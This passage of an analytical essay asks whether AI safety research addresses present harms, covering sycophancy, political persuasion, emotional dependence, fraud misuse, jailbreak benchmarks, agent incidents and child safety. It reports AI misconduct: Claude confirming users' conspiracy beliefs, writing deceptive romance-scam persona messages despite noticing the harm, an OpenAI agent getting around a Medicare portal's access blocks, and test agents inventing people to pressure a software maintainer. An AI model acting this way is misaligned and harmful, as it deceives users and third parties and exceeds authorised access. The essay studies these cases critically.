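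A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and ones where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. On beliefs, for example, a conversation was mild if Claude let a mistaken statistic pass, and severe if it confirmed a user's belief in a government plot. On actions, it was mild if the user asked "should I send this now?" and severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. Opus also rated four conditions that might make matters worse: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so that no researcher read an individual user's chats.

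According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

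In one group of severe cases, the summaries describe users who said they were being watched and persecuted. Claude treated technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy, answering with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In another group, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Distorted beliefs arose most often from Claude agreeing with what the user already thought, and less often from Claude making something up, so the study is partly about sycophancy. Anthropic stresses, though, that users often asked for these answers and seldom questioned them.

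These figures measure the potential for disempowerment, not actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to seeing a doctor. Patients depend on doctors for prescriptions and for their understanding of their own illness, so the potential for disempowerment is high, but a good doctor may do them no harm. Transcripts also seldom show what users believed or did afterwards, such as whether someone who had Claude write a furious message to her sister sent it or deleted it.

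The team looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who came back and said of a message, "it wasn't me". They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations in the sample (roughly 720) and for actions in 0.018% (roughly 270), but none for value judgements. They regard these figures as lower bounds, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That seems right as far as detection goes, but the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the users who believed in a conspiracy would have done so without Claude.

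The ratings deserve some caution. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A conversation that Opus rated severe and a person rated moderate would pass, even though the headline rates depend on the difference between those two levels.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average where there were signs that a user had adopted a value judgement or taken an action under Claude's influence, but users who had taken on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. OpenAI had blamed thumbs-up ratings for the GPT-4o failure, and the Claude study suggests that the people a chatbot has misled most badly may be among those who rate it favourably.

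In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. Different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal matters with Claude.

### How far chatbots can change minds and votes

AISI has put more effort into political persuasion than into flattery. In its best-known study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to move each participant towards a given position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the team compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

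The paper reports a total of 76,977 "participants", the sum of 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 people in three separate experiments. Anyone who joined two of them is counted twice, so the total is best read as the number of responses, not different people. A later study by some of the same researchers, described below, reported the two figures separately and had about a fifth more responses than people.

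The average effect was 9.4 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model and methods, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written, and between 36% and 42% of the chats' effect remained a month later.

Personal information and model size both mattered less than is commonly feared. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a "reward model", which picked the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies at each turn. This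 raised a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need one of the big companies' models.

Of eight rhetorical strategies, giving people a lot of facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. But claims became less accurate as their number grew. The fact-checking system rated 81% of claims as accurate across all conditions. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 78% as accurate under other instructions, but only 62% when the model was told to concentrate on information. In the most persuasive setup, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

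However, the false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more convincing. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model producing dozens of claims may run out of reliable ones. If so, people in these experiments changed their minds mostly because of the amount of apparent evidence, and came to believe some false claims as well. It is debatable whether this counts as manipulation, but it is worse than honest argument.

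Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, and collected 17,950 responses. After a persuasive conversation averaging seven minutes, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Piling up facts, the best method in the *Science* study, came last of eight for signing. The conversations mainly got already sympathetic people to act. The *Science* results may therefore be a poor guide to how chatbot propaganda would affect behaviour.

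In both studies, researchers told the models to persuade and paid people to listen. AISI acknowledged in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems maliciously at scale. Both studies therefore test something existing models can do, but the harm is still mostly hypothetical. The same is true of Google DeepMind's main work on the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers explicitly instructed a model to manipulate people, and it changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. In the finance studies, participants faced simulated investment decisions. The results varied by domain, so a model that passes a test on elections may still be dangerous when it gives advice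 about savings. Google DeepMind (2026) described the exercise as simulated misuse, and its frontier safety framework also lists harmful manipulation as a risk.

AISI's study of voters is much closer to ordinary life. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the general election of July 2024. About a third of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote. In randomised trials, another 2,858 people researched topics such as immigration and climate change. Using a chatbot increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones about as much as using a search engine did, and it took slightly less time. Instructing GPT-4o to be sycophantic or persuasive made no measurable difference.

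This does not contradict the *Science* study, because these participants were looking up facts for themselves, while that study's participants faced a model arguing for one side of a political question. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". That conclusion applies only to a few models from 2024, most without live web search, used in short sessions in one country. One of the AISI paper's authors worked at Anthropic, whose Claude was among the models tested. Still, critics who ask safety researchers to study present-day harm have to accept that the researchers will sometimes find little of it.

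### Attachment without much benefit

OpenAI had studied emotional reliance shortly before the GPT-4o failure. In the spring of 2025, its researchers and the MIT Media Lab published two papers, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran a four-week randomised trial in which people used a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had different types of conversation. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising, emotional dependence and "problematic use", meaning signs of addiction such as preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms and loss of control.

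*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a trial in which both the form and the content of conversations with a chatbot affected dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, ended up more dependent on it. OpenAI's staff helped design the trial and analyse the results, which is an obvious conflict of interest. It also means the company had its own evidence about dependence before it released the flattering update.

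*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026), more recent work with OpenAI, reports that talking to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day over 28 days reduced people's preference for seeking support from other people by 10.3% and raised their preference for seeking it from AI by 11.6%. Shi and Fang argue that emotional reliance on AI usually starts by accident, when someone using a general chatbot for a practical task mentions a personal problem and gets a kind answer. Rules that cover only dedicated companion apps would miss most of these people. The figures measure stated preferences, though, and people who say they would rather talk to a chatbot may still see their friends as often as before.

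The most thorough trials come from AISI and Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers controlled how friendly the AI was with a steering vector, a pattern they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity in varying amounts. At one end of the scale the model joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship, and at the other it was cold and formal. Steering vectors come from interpretability, the branch of safety research whose conference abstracts almost never mention harm to people.

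Participants at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Users of these versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points), a stronger sense that the AI understood them (10 points) and slightly more reliance on it (about 3 points) than users of the colder versions. Their sadness also grew over the month, while their feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. Four weeks of conversations brought no detectable benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

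The effects were modest, and a lack of benefit is not the same as harm. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. The topic of conversation also affected reliance more than the model's personality did. Talking about emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by almost 9 points. But the trial suggests that a developer who tunes a chatbot to please people in a first conversation will overestimate how much they will like it a month later, and may make it harder to give up. Moderately relationship-seeking versions, somewhat warmer than the unsteered model, produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the industry is moving in that direction, with relationship-seeking behaviour rising by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. A third of the people in the longer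 trial had already used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year.

### Does a second motive disqualify the work?

A critic can accept all of this and still say it doesn't count as attention to present-day harms. On this view, safety researchers study flattery and reliance to prepare for a later catastrophe, and the critic objects to that preoccupation.

The Claude study is the hardest case. Two of its authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government as AI takes over the roles that give them influence. *Who's in Charge?* connects the two. It argues that teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone before AI competes on its own, and that if the people in those teams have stopped acting on their own values, more and more important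 work will drift away from what anyone wants. It also mentions, as a form of existential risk, a future in which humans become "substrates" through which AI lives. Anthropic's summary presents the research as a first attempt to measure something that had mostly come up in theoretical discussions of AI risk.

Yet the findings would stand without those sentences. The conversations took place in December 2025 between a commercial product and its customers, and some of those customers said they regretted what they had done. A laboratory that counts flu hospitalizations to prepare for the next pandemic has still measured flu. Excluding work because of its authors' fears would also be odd, because if two teams published identical figures, only the less worried team would get credit for studying present-day harm.

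The objection is stronger as a point about selection, because a researcher's motive affects which harms seem worth studying and what to measure. The three categories in the Claude study come from a concern with people losing control of their own lives. Researchers who had started from customers' complaints might have asked how much money people had lost, or interviewed them. Anthropic lists interviews with users as future work. Sycophancy also interests safety researchers because it may be linked to later deception. A harm with no such connection to future systems is less likely to interest the same teams, however many people it affects. So the work on sycophancy counts as work on present-day harm, but it is weak evidence that these teams would take up other harms as readily.

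By late October 2026 AISI's blog had carried five posts labelled "Human Influence" and thirteen labelled "Red Team", a heading that covers attacks on safeguards and tests for sabotage. The five were about the three AISI studies of flattery, persuasion and voters, whether people want AI to seem human, and whether chatbots admit to being machines when asked. Blog posts are a crude measure, and the trials by Kirk and colleagues have no post of their own. Even so, AISI seems to have done serious work on these harms while spending more of its time on others.

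### Which came first, the research or the harm

The record on timing is mixed. Anthropic's researchers wrote about sycophancy two years before it became a scandal, and the first of the MIT and OpenAI papers came out the month before. Most of the measurement came later. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that conversations with chatbots had sent some people into delusion, which prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. By the time Kirk and colleagues published in December, there were already lawsuits over the deaths of young users. The Claude study followed in January 2026. Safety researchers saw the mechanism early, but journalists and families described the worst results before anyone at the companies published figures on how common they might be. Some delay was unavoidable, because researchers can't measure a rate of 1 in 1,300 until a product has many users.

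The clearest product change was OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update within days, apparently in response to users' complaints rather than a paper. Models have since become less sycophantic. In AISI's tests, GPT-4o scored much higher for sycophancy than GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says its own models have improved with each generation. Training aimed at the problem is a likely reason, but it's hard to trace the improvement to particular studies.

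There has been less visible progress on reliance. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly assess one exchange at a time, so they can miss a pattern that builds up over weeks, such as a user who gradually stops making decisions without Claude. It says studying individual users over time could help it design better protection. When Anthropic published the study, it announced no change to Claude based on its findings.

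## Criminal misuse, jailbreaks and unauthorised acts by AI agents

A chatbot that flatters people or makes them dependent puts its users at risk, but the victim of criminal misuse is usually someone else, who may never have used an AI product. Everyday misuse covers fraud, harassment and ordinary hacking, while catastrophic misuse means using AI to develop weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Safety teams publish on both, though a critic may suspect that victims of everyday misuse get only the attention left over from catastrophic misuse.

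Some safeguards protect against both fraud and biological threats. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a fraudulent network of dating apps and several scientists working on dangerous viruses, whom Anthropic does not accuse of intending harm. The app operators and some of the scientists reached Claude through resellers, who disguise their customers' location to get round Anthropic's ban on certain countries. Better detection of resellers would hinder both groups, as would checks on who customers are, which Anthropic now considers necessary for advanced biology. But a filter that recognises questions about viruses does not protect dating-app users who are paying to message fake profiles.

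### How much help a fraudster gets from a chatbot

AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* says criminal misuse of advanced AI "is already here" and advertises jobs for people to study it. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, the institute's researchers have since worked with police and policy experts to build a way of measuring misuse in three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and CEO impersonation, in which a swindler poses as the boss to get an employee to transfer money (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). They cite a figure of £106 million a year for the losses to romance fraud alone in the UK.

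Each scenario runs through six stages of a crime, from planning to avoiding detection and reaching more victims, with two questions at each stage. There are versions for a lone amateur, a lone offender with technical skills and an organised group. The user admits to a criminal purpose in half of the prompts and gives an innocent one in the rest. Mai and colleagues collected 20,088 answers from fourteen models and had GPT-4.1 grade each on two six-point scales. The first, actionability, measures how ready the answer is for use in a crime. A refusal scores 1, generic information 2, material that a criminal could use at once 4, and a tool that could do the work almost unaided 6. The second measures whether the answer offers more than an ordinary web search would.

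The answers scored 1 or 2 for actionability in 88.5% of cases and for information in 67.5%. Overall, 5.6% of answers scored 4 or more for actionability, compared with 22.5% of answers from "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their safeguards. The choice of model affected actionability more than the type of fraud or the offender's skill did, and larger or newer models were not consistently more helpful. When the prompts gave an innocent purpose, average actionability ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer.

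Mai and colleagues conclude that criminals get little useful information from current models unless they work hard to defeat the safeguards. That seems fair for the big companies' chatbots, but a fraudster can choose the uncensored Llama. A criminal can also ask again after a refusal, so one useful answer in eighteen may be enough. The researchers tried only simple ways of getting round safeguards and tested only text, although much of the AI fraud on record involves fake pictures and video. They also had experts judge what a web search would turn up, when they could have had people search.

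Safeguards seem to detect hacking more readily than manipulation. When the user admitted to a criminal purpose, the models refused nearly everything for identity theft, the most technical of the three crimes, with an average actionability of 1.17. The average was 1.46 for romance scams and 1.62 for CEO impersonation. These differences are small, but they suggest that protection is weakest against crimes that consist mostly of talking to someone.

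### What the companies' threat reports record

The dating-app case in Anthropic's report shows misuse that the AISI tests could easily miss. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote messages for over 4,700 invented personas, which chatted with at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio also used real people, roughly one for every three personas, to make video calls and allay suspicion.

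Mai and colleagues tested whether a model would advise a criminal. This studio needed little advice and instead used Claude to write about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, its written reasoning identified the harm, but it continued. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

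Anthropic's report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and the unauthorised copying of Claude's abilities by rival developers. Much of the hacking had ordinary victims. Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment-card records. They also got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users stood out more for how they organised AI to carry out an attack than for their technical skill.

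OpenAI's reports vary a good deal in subject. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams, other frauds and four covert influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is entirely about two Chinese social media campaigns, about data centres and American tariffs. Most of their posts got little or no response. One of the campaigns had links to accounts spreading false stories about OpenAI itself, which may help to explain why the company gave it so much space.

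OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for fake romances, bogus investments and threats from invented police officers. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The scammers' conversations mentioned individuals who had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. Some users also kept records of workers' debts and fines and discussed detention and escape attempts, so some of the people typing the messages were probably victims of trafficking. The report is evidence against the view that safety teams see only abstract "threat actors".

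Google concentrates on hackers. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) summarises Google's September report, which described espionage by groups linked to China and a campaign that could steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in six hours. Human attackers were still involved, and many of the techniques were experimental. By 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) stated in its title that activity by AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision, had crossed "a significant threshold". Google's short notice of that report, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), promotes one of the company's own security products. Google therefore has a commercial interest in how alarming the findings sound, though that is no reason to disbelieve them.

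This substantial body of work on everyday misuse counts against the output claim, but it is much weaker evidence of how common such misuse is. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. That selection leaves out routine fraud, such as using a chatbot to correct the grammar of a fake invoice, which may be very common. The companies also see only their own customers, so their reports don't cover people who run uncensored models at home.

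Harassment gets the least attention. None of Anthropic's seven areas covers a person who uses AI to torment a former partner or a classmate. OpenAI's June report does describe harassment, but of Chinese dissidents by people apparently working in the interests of the Chinese state. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of the dissidents, Li Ying. The companies' investigators look for organised groups, and most victims of harassment are not targeted by one.

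The reports also don't add up to an estimate of losses, which safety researchers may want. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, compares 27 existing estimates of what cybercrime costs, counting stolen money, the cost of recovering from attacks and spending on defence. One purpose is to help developers judge when a future model might cause enough extra damage to trigger stronger safeguards. Nobody can measure extra damage without knowing the present level, so a study that looks ahead to later models has to start with current losses.

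### Whose harm jailbreak research guards against

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block. Researchers look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix them, and they usually measure success on a benchmark, a standard list of requests that a model should refuse. The best-known benchmarks are broad. HarmBench (2024) covers hacking, harassment, disinformation, copyright violations and other illegal acts, as well as chemical and biological weapons. JailbreakBench (2024) has categories for fraud, harassment and invasion of privacy. Mai and colleagues think that broad benchmarks may still miss risks that worry people who deal with crime, so they took their scenarios to the police.

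A team that reports a new defence on one of these benchmarks is, in principle, protecting victims of fraud and bullying as well as potential victims of a chemical attack. How well the defence protects them in practice is less certain, because a single request for a scam email is a poor test of whether a model would assist a six-week romance scam, and an average score can improve while the score for one category stays bad.

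The companies' strongest safeguards have a narrower purpose. Anthropic uses a biological classifier, a separate program that screens conversations and blocks dangerous ones, to keep novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons. In May 2026 it blocked every exchange that Anthropic linked to a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. It also limited a researcher planning similar experiments on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic has recently added classifiers for powerful explosives and other weapons. Its most capable models also have strong restrictions on hacking, but the dating-app personas met almost no refusals.

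The contrast supports the critics, but priorities don't fully explain it. A filter can often recognise a dangerous virus from a single request, but nobody can recognise a romance scam from a single affectionate message, because companion apps send millions of them to people who know they are talking to a machine. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any one exchange. Some biology requests are similarly ambiguous. In two cases about venoms and toxins, the classifier let through most of the work, as Anthropic intended, because the research could have led to painkillers as well as poisons.

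This defence is only partly convincing. The studio instructed the personas never to admit that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. Claude detected harm in some of the conversations. A system that looked at whole accounts might have detected thousands of characters with the same instructions, and Anthropic did eventually find the network by investigating. If companies put as much effort into detecting patterns of fraud as into biology, they could probably catch more of it sooner, though they might also annoy many legitimate companion services.

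Research on jailbreaks can help fraud victims even when it is motivated by concern about weapons. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way of finding universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against "the best defended systems". Repairs would also protect against swindlers if they made the model itself harder to manipulate, but not if they only changed the biological filter. The gap between ordinary and uncensored models in the fraud tests suggests that general safety training already gives everyday victims some protection, although other differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

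### When a predicted harm arrives

Events in 2026 made it harder to class fraud as a present harm and rogue AI as a future one. Safety researchers had studied hacking by AI and agents that ignore their limits for years, and critics had regularly cited both as speculative risks. In November 2025 Anthropic described one suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely by itself. By September 2026 it was reporting that every kind of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the method. AI let them work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, and ordinary cybercrime had grown in scale and severity.

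The case that drew the most attention to agents themselves began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, a statistics site belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked the agent from accessing some information. The agent got around the blocks and viewed non-public files containing aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the effects "relatively minor".

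Ministers were angrier about how the breach was handled. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for public disclosures. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had failed to detect it. The emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest that officials were slow as well.

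AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in AISI's own testing. In late July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the developers' anti-hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

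Romance scammers also invent people to win someone's trust, but here nobody had asked for the deception. AISI says that this kind of deception, used by an agent to complete its own task, had until recently been "largely theoretical". It also urges caution, because the agents may not have known that the people were real, and because in some runs a mistake in the instructions made an agent believe it could not finish the task within the rules. Public versions of these models do not run under such conditions. Even so, the maintainer was a real person, and the danger came from a safety institute's own test.

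These incidents don't all count as present-day harm. The Medicare agent was running in an internal evaluation, not a deployed product, and seems to have injured no patient. AISI's agents were also in a test. Both cases are good evidence that a predicted kind of behaviour is real, but weak evidence that it is harming many people. The AI-assisted thefts do count, because criminals can make money from the millions of payment-card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers that were stolen. These thefts were the least futuristic cases of 2026, and they affected far more people than the others.

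Safety researchers can still claim some credit for foresight. AISI was testing models' hacking ability by May 2024, so it had two years of measurements when the attacks increased. In July 2026 it estimated that two leading open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. That gives banks and hospitals a rough idea of how long a company's safeguards can keep a new ability away from criminals. Because these systems improve every few months, the fact that a harm hasn't happened yet is a poor reason not to study it. If funders in 2024 had supported only research on harms that already had victims, much of this work might not exist.

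But predicting these risks in published work did not lead to much caution in practice. OpenAI took about two months to notice what its agent had done. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, failed to reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. After its incident, AISI advised that ordinary good security practice remains the most effective response. If so, a small business probably needs someone to update its software more than it needs another measurement of the newest model.

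Being right about hacking also isn't evidence about harms that researchers did not study. Between January and late October 2026, AISI published at least seven blog posts on measurements of models' ability to hack and one on their help with fraud. Hacking deserves a lot of attention, but those seven posts are no substitute for work on stalking or on automated systems that wrongly refuse people loans. Researchers who say the events of 2026 vindicate the whole agenda are generalising too far, much as critics did when they dismissed all of it as science fiction.

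AISI's focus has shifted from some present harms to another. The institute dropped bias, copyright and freedom of speech from its focus when it changed its name in early 2025, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). By July it was recruiting cybercrime specialists.

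## Child safety

Child safety is a useful test of the charge because few people on either side doubt that AI is already harming children. The term covers two harms that have little in common. Offenders can use AI to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), whose victims may never have used an AI product. Chatbots can also harm the children who use them, for instance by encouraging a depressed 14-year-old to hide her plans from her parents. Testing a model for CSAM can be a crime, but no such law stops researchers from checking how a chatbot answers a distressed teenager.

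### The scale of the two harms

The best-known figures on CSAM come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to view abuse imagery. According to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before, and 65% of the videos fell into the most extreme legal category. According to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), the analysts assessed another 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025.

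The total rose much less steeply in 2025 than the number of videos did. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives a combined figure of more than 15,000 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, which suggests at least 7,000 or so in 2024. The trend also depends on whether reports or individual images and videos are counted. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (November 2025), ministers announced that reports of AI-generated CSAM had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. A report is one web page, which may hold many images. The announcement's notes show that the number of images and videos fell over that period, from 6,459 to 5,560.

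None of these figures is an estimate of how much such material exists. The IWF acknowledges in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Childlight, a research institute in Edinburgh, gives a far larger figure: more than 400,000 reports of AI-related child sexual exploitation in 2025, up from about 4,700 in 2023. Its data director, Debi Fry, cautioned that better detection and reporting might explain some of the increase, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

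*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) rejects the view that synthetic imagery is less harmful because it seems to have no direct victim. People have used AI to make abuse images of children who had not previously been abused and new images of known survivors, and in grooming and sexual extortion. Report Remove, a service that blocks intimate pictures from appearing online, had received 420 reports in 2026 from children who believed that someone had faked or altered a picture to make it explicit, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

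There seems to be no comparable count of children harmed by chatbots. *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice* (McLaughlin, 2026) cites a Pew survey which found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots and about 30% use them daily. Those figures measure exposure, and most of those teenagers may be unharmed.

The most serious allegations are in lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under state consumer protection law. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, according to the Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT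 encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. Florida sued in June, and OpenAI faces dozens of private suits. The states have yet to prove their claims, and proving them would not establish how common the harm is.

The attorneys general raised present harms, including those to teenagers, alongside catastrophic ones. Idaho's complaint mentions "lost loved ones" and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" in the same sentence. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the demands include restricting the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that it is aligned with human values.

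### Guidance, pledges and a few results

AISI's main published contribution is a safety protocol that it issued in December 2025 with Thorn, an American child-protection nonprofit. The protocol recommends ways for developers to make models harder to misuse, and for hosting platforms to monitor misuse and control access. It also identifies unsolved technical problems, such as reliably detecting child sexual abuse material in training data. AISI explained its plans the same month in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. It said that it was mapping how offenders create, exchange and use the material, and exploring which outside research it could fund.

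This is policy work and a research plan, with no experimental results. As of late October 2026, no other title on the blog of the AI Security Institute (AISI) mentioned child sexual abuse, and none mentioned minors who use chatbots. Titles are a rough guide to content, and AISI may reasonably keep some findings on child sexual abuse material private to avoid helping offenders.

Thorn had already obtained promises from developers in April 2024, when it and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, announced that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Stability AI had committed to "safety by design". The companies promised, among other things, to keep abuse imagery out of training data and to stress-test their models within the limits of the law. Outsiders could judge whether the companies kept these promises only if the companies published what they had removed and what their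 tests had found. Thorn (2025) calls the later protocol with AISI a roadmap. Neither document measures how well the recommended safeguards work.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users it then claimed, that would be more than a million people a week. It also said that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. This research addresses a present-day harm, but it covers users of all ages, and OpenAI both set the standard for an acceptable answer and graded the answers.

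OpenAI's work specifically for teenagers consists mostly of product policy. In September 2025 it announced that it was building software to estimate whether a user is under 18, so that ChatGPT could treat minors differently. Parents would need to know how often the software mistakes a child for an adult to judge it. In August 2026 the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with parental controls, break reminders, and stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, has questioned whether the protections work as intended.

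McLaughlin reports OpenAI's claim that 90% of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, skills or productivity, and that half of those who use it for conversation take a break when reminded. Neither figure is much evidence of safety, because the teenagers most at risk are presumably among the other 10%, and the half who carry on after a reminder may be the ones who most need to stop.

### When the test is the crime

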